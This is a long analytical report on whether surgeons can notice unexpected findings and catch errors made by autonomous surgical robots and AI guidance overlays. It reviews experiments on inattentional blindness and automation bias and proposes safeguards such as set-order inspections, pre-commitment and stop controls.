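The figure of 12 out of 17 is flattering, because two surprises gave each person two chances. Seven people noticed the screw and seven noticed the nerve, so the rate for either one was 41 per cent. If p is the chance of noticing one surprise, and noticing one has no effect on noticing the other, the chance of noticing at least one is:

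1 − (1 − p)²

With p = 0.41, this gives 65 per cent, close to the observed 71 per cent. A surgeon has only one chance to notice a single stomach tumour, so 41 per cent is the fairer figure to apply to surgery.

Even that may be too high, because it depends on how the researchers asked. They put four questions to each person, starting with "Did you notice anything unusual?" and getting more specific until they named the screw. Only four of the 32 reported anything in answer to the open question, but 13 said they had seen the screw or the nerve when asked about them specifically. Some may have agreed because the question suggested it. Others may have seen the screw and not thought it worth mentioning, but a surgeon who reacts that way to a nodule won't take a biopsy. However, this was an exercise with no patient at risk, and participants could easily have mistaken a screw in a training model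 for part of the equipment.

In a follow-up with 50 surgeons and experienced trainees, Dixon and colleagues (2014) used the same two surprises but gave everyone guidance. Half saw it drawn over the picture and half saw it on a second monitor. Fifteen of the 25 with a second monitor noticed the screw, compared with eight of the 25 with the overlay, a difference that could be chance in groups of this size. More worryingly, only one of the 50 noticed the optic nerve. Hults and colleagues suggest that it stood out less from its surroundings than in the earlier model. In a living patient, failing to notice it could have led to blindness.

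Marcus and colleagues asked 50 medical students and junior doctors who had never used an endoscope to move a probe through a model head and find an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery of the brain. They tested whether the participants also noticed an unexpected surgical clip. Nine out of ten noticed it without guidance, but no more than four in ten did with any kind of guidance. One group had its guidance on a separate screen and most of them still missed the clip, so a cluttered overlay cannot be the only cause. The guidance may have given people something else to look at.

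Unlike Dixon, Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found that an overlay made no real difference to what people noticed. They showed 73 surgeons and trainees a video of a robot-assisted operation to remove part of a kidney, with an overlay for some and without one for others. A swab lay near the edge of the picture and a suture near the centre. The researchers also asked about half of the participants to count the movements of two instruments. Only three of the 39 people who were counting noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who were just watching. The researchers argued that Dixon's participants had missed more with the overlay because they had extra work, such as keeping a tracked probe in line with a camera.

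| Experiment | View or task | Who noticed what |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon, 2013 | Ordinary view | Screw 7 of 17, nerve 7 of 17 |
| | Overlay | Screw 1 of 15, nerve 0 of 15 |
| Dixon, 2014 | Guidance on a second monitor | Screw 15 of 25, nerve 0 of 25 |
| | Overlay | Screw 8 of 25, nerve 1 of 25 |
| Marcus | No guidance | Clip 9 of 10 |
| | Guidance on a separate screen | Clip 4 of 10 |
| | Three kinds of overlay | Clip 2, 4 and 4 of 10 |
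| Hughes-Hallett | Watching only | Swab 16 of 34, suture 31 of 34 |
| | Counting instrument movements | Swab 3 of 39, suture 35 of 39 |

For comparison with the swab, about nine in ten people noticed the suture whether or not they were counting, presumably because it was close to where they were already looking. A surgeon would therefore probably notice a nodule beside the gallbladder, but might well miss one at the edge of the picture. The Colombo nodules lay in four segments of the liver, which gave that team several chances to notice them.

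Surgeons may still have good reason to use guidance. *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* reports a trial in which 36 experienced surgeons removed gallbladders on a simulator. Surgeons with guidance caused fewer perforations and serious complications than those without it. Surgeons who saw the guidance beside the camera picture did better, and found it less distracting, than those who saw it drawn over the picture. These results all concern the planned operation. A patient might do well to accept a slightly higher risk of a missed nodule in return for a lower risk of serious injury, since duct injuries are a known danger of every gallbladder removal and nodules are rare.

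### Whether experience helps

Radiologists can miss things they are not looking for, even though their job is to find abnormalities. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for small lung growths. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth, and 20 of the radiologists missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it.

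Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) used a real abnormality in *The invisible breast cancer*, because an expert might be right to filter out something irrelevant to the work, such as a gorilla. Fifty radiologists looked for lung growths in a series of scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three missed the mass and 15 missed the lymph nodes. Those who missed the mass had as many years of experience on average as those who found it, and were just as good at finding lung growths. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than the others. Hults and colleagues suggest that radiologists missed the mass more often than the lymph nodes because they were searching inside the chest wall and the mass lay outside it. A surgeon concentrating on the gallbladder could likewise miss an abnormality elsewhere.

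Anaesthetists also miss things they are not looking for. *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology* (De Cassai, Negro and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which 699 anaesthetists and trainees planned the care of five imaginary patients. The last patient's chest X-ray had a gorilla's face in the shadow of the heart, and 34 people (4.9 per cent) spotted it. Trainees did slightly better than qualified anaesthetists, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers recruited people through Facebook and could not tell how carefully anyone looked at the X-ray, so the low rate is weak evidence about what anaesthetists notice at work.

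De Cassai and colleagues describe an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which anaesthetists and medical students watched a video of major abdominal surgery and reported anything abnormal. Among the anaesthetists, 90 per cent noticed that the patient's blood pressure had fallen, but only 42 per cent noticed the patient's head moving, and 23 per cent noticed a problem with the line into a large vein. More of the students, 83 per cent, noticed the head movement. Perhaps the anaesthetists had learned to concentrate on the heart and lungs and ignore other things, which the students had not yet learned to do.

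Experience did seem to help in a study of police officers that Hults and colleagues describe. During a simulated traffic stop, about two-thirds of experienced officers noticed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 42 per cent of trainees. Experienced officers have good reason to think there might be a gun in the car, so experience may help when it changes what people expect. That would fit the explanation given by the weight-loss team, which credited closer attention for its rising detection rate for stomach tumours.

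None of these experiments gives a reliable rate for real operations. The surgical experiments were small and used models or video. Three of the four included two surprises, and the reports don't always make clear which answers counted as noticing. Marcus and colleagues tested beginners. Hults and colleagues think the 14 papers clearly show that clinicians miss important things while busy, but are less sure how many of the lapses were true inattentional blindness.

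The experiments could also underestimate how often surgeons notice the unexpected, because an operation lasts much longer than a test and the camera may pass over the liver many times. De Cassai and colleagues cite evidence that people who notice an unexpected object nearly always do so within the first 1.5 seconds. Looking longer at an unchanging picture may therefore add little, but each new view gives the surgeon another chance to notice the object.

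Even so, the third premise is too strong if it means that surgeons reliably notice what they are not looking for. A surgeon who noticed four nodules in ten would still be more useful than SRT-H, which cannot report any. The comparison with software trained to recognise abnormalities is much closer, and assuming that the surgeon sees whatever is on the screen cannot settle it.

### What the console shows and hides

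A robotic console changes what the surgeon can notice. The picture is magnified and three-dimensional, so a small nodule near the instruments may be easier to see than in ordinary keyhole surgery. But as the camera moves closer, it shows less of the abdomen. If d is the camera's distance from the tissue and θ is its angle of view, the width of tissue in the picture is roughly:

w = 2d × tan(θ/2)

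A camera with a 60-degree view shows an area of tissue about 17 cm across from 15 cm away, but only about 6 cm across, or one-ninth of the area, from 5 cm away. This is true of any keyhole camera, but a console with an enclosed viewer also hides the rest of the room from the surgeon.

Surgeons also lose much of their sense of touch. In open surgery, they can run a hand over the liver and feel a firm lump under the surface. Long keyhole instruments convey a little of this feeling. Most da Vinci instruments convey almost none, and surgeons learn to judge firmness by watching how the tissue bends. The newest da Vinci model can use instruments that measure force and pass some of it back to the surgeon's hands. This should help surgeons pull gently on tissue, but it is a poor substitute for feeling the whole surface of an organ.

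People at the operating table can see things that a surgeon at the console cannot. The bedside assistant can see a robotic arm pressing on the patient's leg or two arms about to collide, and the anaesthetist can see the blood pressure falling. Both can usually see the camera picture too. Suppose the surgeon has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a nodule, and the assistant and a trainee each have a 30 per cent chance. If these chances were independent, the chance that at least one of them would notice it would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 71 per cent. In practice, it would probably be lower, because all three are watching the same part of the abdomen and thinking about the same duct.

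Whoever sees the nodule then has to tell the surgeon, and robotic operating rooms make that harder. Simonson, Corpin and Steele (2025) observed 75 robotic operations and write in *Miscommunication associated with flow disruptions in the robotic operating room* that miscommunication occurs up to three times an hour. *Speech communication interference in the robotic operating room* attributes about two-thirds of such problems to people doing something else at the same time, and another 11 per cent to loud equipment, including the robot. About a fifth happened at a critical moment. Nearly all the problems delayed the operation, and some distracted the team from monitoring the patient and led to near misses. Surgeons sometimes leaned out of the console to repeat themselves, or the team relayed messages through someone else. Operating rooms can be noisy without a robot, so the robot probably doesn't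 cause all of these problems.

Tiferes, Bisantz and colleagues found that the vast majority of exchanges between the surgeon at the console and the assistant at the patient's right side were nonverbal. This works well for routine tasks. An assistant who sees blood collecting can bring in a suction tube without saying anything, and the surgeon will see it arrive. But there is no routine response to a suspicious patch of liver, and the surgeon may not know what the assistant is worried about until somebody mentions it.

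### Noticing while a robot operates

Hults and colleagues searched for experiments in October 2022 and found 14 papers, none of which involved a surgeon supervising an autonomous robot. The existing evidence is therefore indirect, and it supports two opposite predictions.

Automation could free the surgeon's attention by taking over tasks such as placing clips. People in the kidney video experiment noticed the swab far more often when they had no counting to do, and Colan and colleagues' review of robotic assistants found that automating the camera generally reduced surgeons' workload. But new technology doesn't always reduce workload. Dixon, Chan and colleagues, in *Three-dimensional virtual navigation versus conventional image guidance*, compared two kinds of guidance in 37 surgeons and trainees and found no significant difference in workload. Surgeons who did the most operations of this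 type reported less mental effort than the others, so practice mattered more than the display. In earlier trials, similar guidance had reduced workload, though in at least one of them the comparison group had no guidance.

The other prediction is that automation will narrow the surgeon's attention to the robot. A supervisor has to follow the instruments closely to catch the robot's mistakes. This is similar to counting instrument movements, and only three of the 39 people given that task could report the swab. The 34 who just watched had no responsibility for what happened in the video. A real supervisor who watched as casually might see more of the liver but react too late to a misplaced clip.

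The second prediction seems more likely while the robot is clipping or cutting, because a conscientious supervisor will then be concentrating on the instrument tips. The first might hold during safer stretches, such as when the robot holds tissue still or returns to its starting position. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's action even when it is wrong, complicates both predictions. A supervisor who trusts the robot too much may stop checking the clips but not use the spare attention to look elsewhere.

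An experiment could settle this fairly directly. Researchers would randomly assign surgeons either to perform part of a gallbladder removal themselves or to supervise a robot doing it. The liver would have one nodule in both cases, and the researchers would ask the surgeons an open question before mentioning nodules. They would need about 80 surgeons in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 20 per cent in the share who notice the nodule. Each surgeon could take part only once, because afterwards they would expect another surprise. The largest of the four surgical experiments had 73 participants in total, and recruiting twice as many surgeons would be expensive.

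### Making the unexpected expected

De Cassai and colleagues call for "ever-growing attention", but telling surgeons to pay more attention is unlikely to help much if noticing the unexpected isn't an ability. Changing the task so that the abnormality is no longer unexpected is more promising.

Williams and colleagues obtained the best evidence for this in a second experiment, in which they gave 30 different radiologists the scan with the breast mass, a normal scan, and a list of possible findings to tick, including lung nodules, a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Only one of the 30 missed the mass, compared with 33 of the 50 in the first experiment, and three missed the lymph nodes. The mass was therefore easy to see for people looking for it. The list probably helped more than a general reminder would have, since it named the abnormality. The radiologists also no longer had to mark every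 lung growth, which left them more time and attention for the rest of the scan.

Surgeons could do something similar by inspecting the abdomen in a set order before touching the gallbladder. The surgeon would move the camera over each organ in turn, perhaps both lobes of the liver, the diaphragm, the stomach, the spleen, the visible bowel and the pelvis, and say aloud whether each looked normal. Examining each organ would be the surgeon's main task for a few seconds. Careful surgeons already look round, but with a set order they would be less likely to skip the liver on a busy day, and saying the result aloud would give the assistant or anaesthetist a chance to disagree.

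The first inspection has to come before any irreversible step. For the Doncaster woman with the growth on her bowel, that meant before the surgeons divided her stomach. A second inspection at the end would still help, because moving the organs can uncover areas that were hidden earlier. The surgeon could also check for bleeding or a forgotten swab once the demanding part was over.

If the two inspections together took three minutes per patient, surgeons would spend about six hours on them for each patient with a finding they would act on, at the Doncaster rate of eight patients in 1,000. The time spent per *additional* finding could be longer, because surgeons would have noticed some of these abnormalities anyway. A thorough inspection would also reveal more harmless abnormalities, so surgeons should decide in advance which findings to leave alone.

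If guidance draws the eye, surgeons could also turn it off during the inspection and back on for the dissection. Showing an overlay only on demand may not be enough, because the group that had this option in the experiment by Marcus and colleagues still noticed the clip only four times in ten. *Speech communication interference in the robotic operating room* suggests microphones and headsets as a possible remedy. These would make it easier for somebody at the table to report what they had seen.

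An autonomous robot could require the inspection before starting. It could move the camera along the route, stop at each organ and wait for the surgeon to record whether it looked normal. But surgeons might learn to press "normal" seven times in a row without really looking. Hults and colleagues suggest another safeguard, an added review by people with different expectations or goals. In an operating room, the reviewer could be an assistant or trainee who has no clip to watch and whose only job for those few minutes is to look for abnormalities.

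## Whether surgeons catch a machine's mistakes

According to the fourth premise, the surgeon will catch the machine's errors and can take over in time, but experiments suggest that surgeons miss many of these errors. Catching them should be easier than spotting a liver nodule while removing a gallbladder, because the surgeon knows what to check and the error is in the middle of the picture. Nobody asks a surgeon to look for nodules during that operation, whereas a surgeon who supervises a robot is there partly to check where it puts the clips.

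### Automation bias, complacency and trust

Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as using a machine's cues in place of one's own careful search for information, according to *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software. Their definition covers two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, for example by cutting along a line the software has wrongly drawn across the main bile duct. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as a small bleed that the software would usually have marked.

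Robots blur this distinction. A surgeon has to act to follow a line on a screen, but a robot closing a clip will carry on unless somebody stops it, so doing nothing amounts to accepting the clip.

Automation bias differs from inattentional blindness because the surgeon's job is to judge the clip, yet the surgeon may look straight at a misplaced one and still let it pass. Complacency means checking too little, for example by inspecting the first of six clips and assuming the rest are fine. *The digital scalpel*, an article on surgical innovation, treats complacency and automation bias as results of the same process, in which growing trust makes people worse at detecting errors.

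*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, which resembles complacency and is plausibly negligent, from a strong form, in which people defer to the machine and give up their own judgement. The two may need different remedies. Looking for longer might have helped a surgeon who barely glanced at the duct to catch the error, but it would not have helped one who saw the problem and decided that the software must know better.

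Trusting a machine can be reasonable even if it sometimes makes mistakes. If software correctly finds the edge of the gallbladder 95 times in 100 and a trainee does so 80 times, the trainee would make fewer errors overall by following the software. To show that trust is excessive, researchers need to know how people respond when the machine is right, or what they would have decided without it.

### Nineteen surgeons and a mock AI

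Morais and colleagues (2026) tested whether surgeons catch an AI's mistakes in a two-phase controlled experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy*. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter, gives the main results. Nineteen surgeons judged incisions that a mock AI suggested, drawn over 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

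The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong suggestions (60.6 per cent) and 76.9 per cent of the right ones. Overall, 65.4 per cent of their decisions were correct. These percentages fit a total of about 160 right suggestions, which gives the following approximate counts:

| Suggestion | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 43 | 28 | 71 |
| Right | 123 | 37 | 160 |

On these counts, surgeons who accepted every suggestion without looking would have been correct 160 times out of 231 (69 per cent), slightly more often than the surgeons who reviewed them. But this comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The surgeons who reviewed the suggestions avoided 28 wrong incisions but also rejected 37 good ones. A wrong incision can injure a bile duct, while rejecting a good suggestion may only require a second look, so even such a weak review seems well worth having.

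### Telling right from wrong

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. Here, a hit is rejecting a wrong suggestion, and a false alarm is rejecting a right one. The measure of how well the surgeons told them apart is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The surgeons' hit rate was 39.4 per cent and their false-alarm rate was 23.1 per cent, so:

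d′ = z(0.394) − z(0.231) ≈ −0.27 − (−0.74) = 0.47

The surgeons were poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. A d′ of zero would mean that they rejected both equally often. With a d′ of 0.47, a surgeon who saw one right and one wrong suggestion side by side would pick out the wrong one about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. With a d′ of 2, the figure would be about 92 per cent.

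This is a calculation from the pooled figures, not a result from Morais and colleagues' paper. It treats 19 surgeons as one person, so it could hide a few who were very good at spotting errors. With so few decisions, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the range would be wider if it accounted for each surgeon judging several frames.

The surgeons were also biased towards accepting suggestions. If they had been equally ready to accept and reject, with the same d′, they would have rejected about 59 per cent of the wrong suggestions and 41 per cent of the right ones. Telling surgeons to be more suspicious could have roughly this effect. They would catch more errors but also reject more good suggestions, without getting better at telling the two apart. They would need a clearer view or a better understanding of the anatomy to tell them apart better.

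### What still frames leave out

A surgeon who is unsure which tube is the duct can lift the gallbladder, look from the other side or clear away more tissue. These checks are impossible with a still frame, so the experiment may underestimate how many errors surgeons would catch in an operation. But these surgeons had no instruments to control and no bleeding to manage, which should have made checking easier.

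The error rate was also unrealistically high. About three in ten suggestions were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using such software. Surgeons who saw one error in several hundred suggestions might check less carefully, or might trust the software with good reason. Because the AI was a mock-up, the experiment also doesn't show how often real software makes mistakes or whether those mistakes are as easy to spot.

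The acceptance rates don't show how many surgeons would have chosen the wrong incision without any overlay, and that number could be fairly high. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, a pilot study of gallbladder surgery, tested trainees five or six years after they qualified, most of whom had done dozens of these operations. Without help, they identified the surface of the gallbladder with only 62 per cent accuracy. Trainees with the software's guidance did better and chose safer places to start dissecting.

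Software guidance may help inexperienced surgeons most, but they are also likely to be the least able to catch its errors. A trainee who cannot find the gallbladder's surface without help has little basis for overruling software that has marked it in the wrong place. This complicates plans to use robots where fully trained surgeons are scarce.

### Experience and time pressure

There is better evidence on experience from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

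When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The three groups were almost equally accurate otherwise, so a hospital could not have used their usual accuracy to predict who would resist bad advice.

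Some of this may be deference to advice of any kind. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. A surgeon might therefore be about as likely to follow wrong advice about a duct from a senior colleague as from a machine. The same paper cites older work in which wrong prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided, so a lack of skill alone cannot explain their errors.

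Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, made the same comparison with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once independently and once with AI support. The AI improved their performance overall, but 7 per cent of the results showed automation bias, meaning that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60.6 per cent in the incision experiment, which is the share of wrong suggestions that surgeons accepted, whatever they would have decided alone.

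Pathologists also moved their estimates part of the way towards the AI's. A simple model of this, called anchoring, is a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

If a pathologist's estimate is 30 per cent, the AI's is 50 per cent and the weight on the AI's estimate (w) is 0.25, the final estimate is 35 per cent. Averaging can improve accuracy when both estimates are roughly right. It makes less sense for a decision such as which of two tubes to clip, because there is no safe compromise.

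Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent in Aubreville's experiment, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Participants with more experience or more belief in their own ability tended to rely less on the AI, while those who were more confident during the assisted decisions tended to rely on it more. A supervising surgeon's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the surgeon has checked the clip independently.

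Surgeons can also rate a machine's reasoning too highly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports an experiment in which Leon and colleagues had surgeons rate how five language models handled 15 complex heart surgery scenarios. The surgeons then saw expert answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57 per cent from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59 per cent the other way. Leon and colleagues concluded that the main problem was accepting reasoning that was plausible but wrong. The expert answers may also have swayed the surgeons. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included OpenAI's o1.

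*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident language could make automation bias worse, though none of the studies it identified tested this directly. STITCHES gives some reason for concern in surgery. It reports that more targeted prompts made an AI's narration of gallbladder operations sound more like a surgeon's but did not make its safety checks reliable.

### Whether overlays narrow the search

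A machine's marks could also draw a surgeon's attention away from the rest of the picture, as overlays seemed to do in some of the experiments with unexpected objects. A surgeon actively looking for injuries might be less affected.

*AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* tested whether an AI overlay called EUREKA helped surgeons recognise real injuries in videos of keyhole bowel surgery. Researchers randomly assigned surgeons to watch with or without the overlay and to record an injury when they thought one had occurred. In one video, the share who recognised the injury was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlay. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 points higher, so the overlay could have helped a good deal or done slight harm.

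Surgeons without an advanced certificate in endoscopic surgery did better with the overlay. Among certified surgeons, 70.4 per cent recognised the injury with it and 84.6 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The overlay may have distracted them or disrupted their usual way of searching, but the paper calls that explanation speculative. The overlay did not increase the number of false reports of injury.

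Testing surgeons during live operations would be fairer. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a copy of a trial registration, describes a randomised trial planned for 70 participants. One AI model colours safe areas for dissection green and unsafe areas red, and another gives written feedback on whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view of safety. The trial began in September 2025 and was due to finish in July 2026. To measure automation bias, researchers would also need to record what the surgeon did each time the models were wrong.

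### Rejecting good advice

Surgeons can also trust a machine too little. Agler lists "automation rejection" as a separate risk of autonomous devices, because users who reject sound actions may lose the clinical benefit. In the experiment by Morais and colleagues, surgeons rejected nearly a quarter of the correct suggestions.

Rejecting correct suggestions matters more as machines improve. Suppose software makes 1,000 suggestions and ten are wrong. At the rates in the incision experiment, surgeons would reject four of the ten wrong ones and 229 of the 990 right ones, or about 57 good suggestions for every error caught. This might still be worthwhile if each rejection led to a brief second look, but if the surgeon made a different cut each time, some of those cuts would be worse than the ones the software suggested.

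The rates would probably change, because a surgeon who kept finding the software right would start to accept more of its output. That would be sensible on average, but it would leave the surgeon less prepared for the rare error. A similar problem arises when software classifies growths in the bowel, and *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* cites work by van der Zander and colleagues on matching endoscopists' trust to the software's output.

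Researchers have to allow for this when they design experiments. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a test of emergency decision support in which each of 35 clinicians received nine correct and three incorrect recommendations. The researchers wanted enough errors to measure over-reliance, but not so many that clinicians would stop trusting the system. They also made the errors realistic by placing them on borderline decisions. Clinicians would presumably find an absurd recommendation easier to reject, so the measured rate of automation bias depends heavily on which errors the researchers choose.

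### Deciding before the machine does

One remedy is for the surgeon to commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's output. The surgeon could mark the duct on the screen before the robot clipped anything. The robot would then show its own target and proceed only if the two matched. This would guard against both complacency and deference, because the surgeon would have to examine the anatomy without a suggestion from the robot.

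The method would also direct attention to the difficult cases, because the team could stop and look again whenever the surgeon and the robot disagreed. If the surgeon were wrong 10 per cent of the time and the robot 5 per cent, independently of each other, exactly one of them would be wrong in 14 per cent of cases and both in 0.5 per cent. The second figure would be higher in practice, because scarring or an unusual duct could cause both to make a mistake.

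Committing to a judgement before seeing the machine's is unlikely to be a complete solution. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made independent estimates first, and still abandoned some correct ones after receiving wrong advice. But every pathologist followed this procedure, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse they would have done if they had seen the AI's estimate first. A surgeon also can't commit in advance to every small movement of a robot, so the method would suit a few important decisions, such as what to clip and where to cut.

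### Showing or withholding uncertain answers

A machine could also display its confidence level, so that surgeons know when to check most carefully. This only works if the stated confidence is accurate. When software labels structures as the duct with 90 per cent confidence, about nine in ten of them should be the duct. Software can give a wrong answer with high confidence when an image is unfamiliar, so the number may be least reliable when the surgeon needs it most. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* adds that a probability shown to two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify. A "check this" message might therefore be better than "87.42 per cent".

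Another approach is for the software to give no answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with clinicians, this reduced the overall harm from automation bias but made them more likely to miss a condition that was present. One possible reason is that they took the lack of an answer as reassurance. In surgery, if an overlay disappeared over doubtful tissue, surgeons might think it was safe to cut there, so it would be safer to mark the area as unknown.

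### Practising with deliberate errors

Surgeons could practise on a simulator whose software sometimes gives wrong advice, then learn which errors they missed. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build trust before introducing errors. Training with software that is always right could build the same trust in surgeons, though that experiment had no comparison group that saw errors from the start.

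Trainers would have to score false alarms as well as errors caught. Suppose a surgeon judges 20 wrong and 20 right suggestions and rejects 14 of the wrong ones and five of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. After training, the same surgeon rejects 18 wrong suggestions and 11 right ones. d′ is still about 1.2, so the surgeon catches four more errors by being more suspicious, not by getting better at telling good advice from bad. Feedback on the anatomy might improve this ability, but just warning surgeons that the software makes mistakes probably would not.

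### Adding a second reviewer

Hospitals could ask a second person to check the machine's suggestions. If two surgeons judged suggestions independently, each at the rates in the incision experiment, at least one would reject a wrong suggestion 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.606²). But at least one would also reject a right suggestion 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.769²). Together, these results are only slightly better than the estimate for one surgeon who was equally ready to accept and reject suggestions.

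A second reviewer would add more if they had different information from the surgeon, because an assistant looking at the same overlay may make the same mistake. An assistant who saw the plain camera picture and named the structures before hearing anyone else's opinion would provide a more independent check.

### Making it easy to say no

The design of the controls also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct errors attributed to an AI when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The experiment did not involve surgeons or decisions about patients, but a surgeon might also be tempted to accept a doubtful suggestion if rejecting it meant leaving the console or redrawing a whole plan.

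*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recommends adding some friction, with tools that prompt people to reflect or give them reasons to doubt the machine's output. Designers would need to add this friction to accepting suggestions, because making them harder to reject could cause the problem seen in the labelling experiment. A surgical robot, for example, could have one pedal that stops it at any time and require deliberate confirmation before it continues.

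The confirmations would have to be few, or surgeons would give them out of habit. Only two of the 17 steps in SRT-H's clipping and cutting phase are cuts, which can't be undone. The robot could pause before each cut until the surgeon has identified the tube and checked the clips on it.

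## What a surgeon needs in order to take over

A surgeon who spots a robot's mistake still has to stop the robot, and may then have to finish the operation by hand. The fourth premise assumes there will be time for this. Many writers describe the surgeon as "in the loop", but the phrase doesn't specify where the surgeon is or what the robot does if nobody intervenes.

### Four meanings of "in the loop"

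Suppose a robot removing a gallbladder has mistaken the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel, for the small duct that drains the gallbladder. It has clipped the main duct and is about to cut it. If it does, the patient will probably need major surgery to repair the damage. Having a surgeon "in the loop" can mean at least four arrangements, and the patient's chance of avoiding the cut differs greatly between them.

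In the safest of these arrangements, the surgeon approves each step. The robot stops with its scissors open, marks the tube it has selected and waits. The surgeon can take as long as necessary, and can ask the assistant to lift the gallbladder for a view from the other side. Surgeons can still approve a mistake. In the incision experiment, they accepted about six in ten of the wrong suggestions. Approval also covers only what the surgeon saw at the time, so if the tissue slips before the blades close, the robot may cut something that nobody approved.

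In another arrangement, the surgeon watches with a stop control within reach. The robot cuts unless the surgeon stops it, so a moment's inattention has the same result as approval.

A surgeon might also be on call, perhaps in another room and responsible for several operations at once. Hospitals could find this attractive. Agler gives the example of self-adjusting ventilators, which could let staff look after more patients during a pandemic. Having a surgeon on call would work reasonably well if scar tissue hid the duct and the robot stopped to ask for help. But a robot that identified the wrong duct with high confidence would not call the surgeon, and the duct would already be cut through by the time a nurse noticed bile leaking.

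Finally, a surgeon can be held responsible for the result without having any real control over it. A stop button is little use if the robot cuts too quickly for anyone to react, or if the screen doesn't show which tube it is about to cut. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, point out that people keep full legal and ethical responsibility for an operation however much the technology does. They add that researchers have given comparatively little thought to how surgeons can oversee these systems.

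| Arrangement | If the surgeon does nothing | What could still save the duct |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | The robot waits | The surgeon looks again and refuses |
| Watching with a stop control | The robot cuts | The surgeon reacts before the blades close |
| On call | The robot cuts, unless it has already asked for help | The robot detects a problem, or somebody in the room stops it |
| Answering for the result | The robot cuts | Nothing the surgeon can do |

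One operation can combine several of these roles, as the rabbit experiment combined approval of each phase with watching. A hospital could believe that its surgeons are watching with a stop control when they are only answerable for the result. This would happen if the surgeons lacked the time, information, skill or authority to intervene.

### Time

If an instrument is heading for something it shouldn't touch, the time available is the distance divided by the speed:

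t_available = d / v

The time the surgeon needs has several parts:

t_needed = t_notice + t_understand + t_act + t_stop

The last term is the robot's own delay between receiving the command and coming to rest.

As an illustration, suppose an instrument is 10 mm from a vessel and moving towards it at 5 mm per second, so it will reach the vessel in 2 seconds. The surgeon takes 0.8 seconds to notice the movement, 0.9 seconds to understand that the vessel is in danger and 0.4 seconds to press a pedal, and the robot takes another 0.1 seconds to stop. In those 2.2 seconds the instrument travels 11 mm and ends up 1 mm inside the vessel, although the surgeon was alert and did everything right. At half the speed, it would travel 5.5 mm and stop 4.5 mm short of the vessel.

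Some surgical actions take only seconds. Medtronic (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared a robotic instrument that seals vessels up to 7 mm wide in about 2 seconds. A surgeon operates this instrument from a console, so nobody has to interrupt a machine. But if an autonomous robot used a similar instrument, a supervisor who noticed only when sealing began that it was the wrong vessel would have at most 2 seconds to stop the robot, and probably less, because the heat would damage the vessel before the seal was complete. Agler lists among the risks of autonomous devices that the machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it.

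Selecting the wrong duct is a different sort of problem because the robot's movement looks normal. The scissors approach the main bile duct just as they would approach the right one, so the surgeon has to detect the error from the anatomy. Because the anatomy is visible well before the cut, the surgeon may have a minute or more to catch the mistake if they know which tube the robot has selected.

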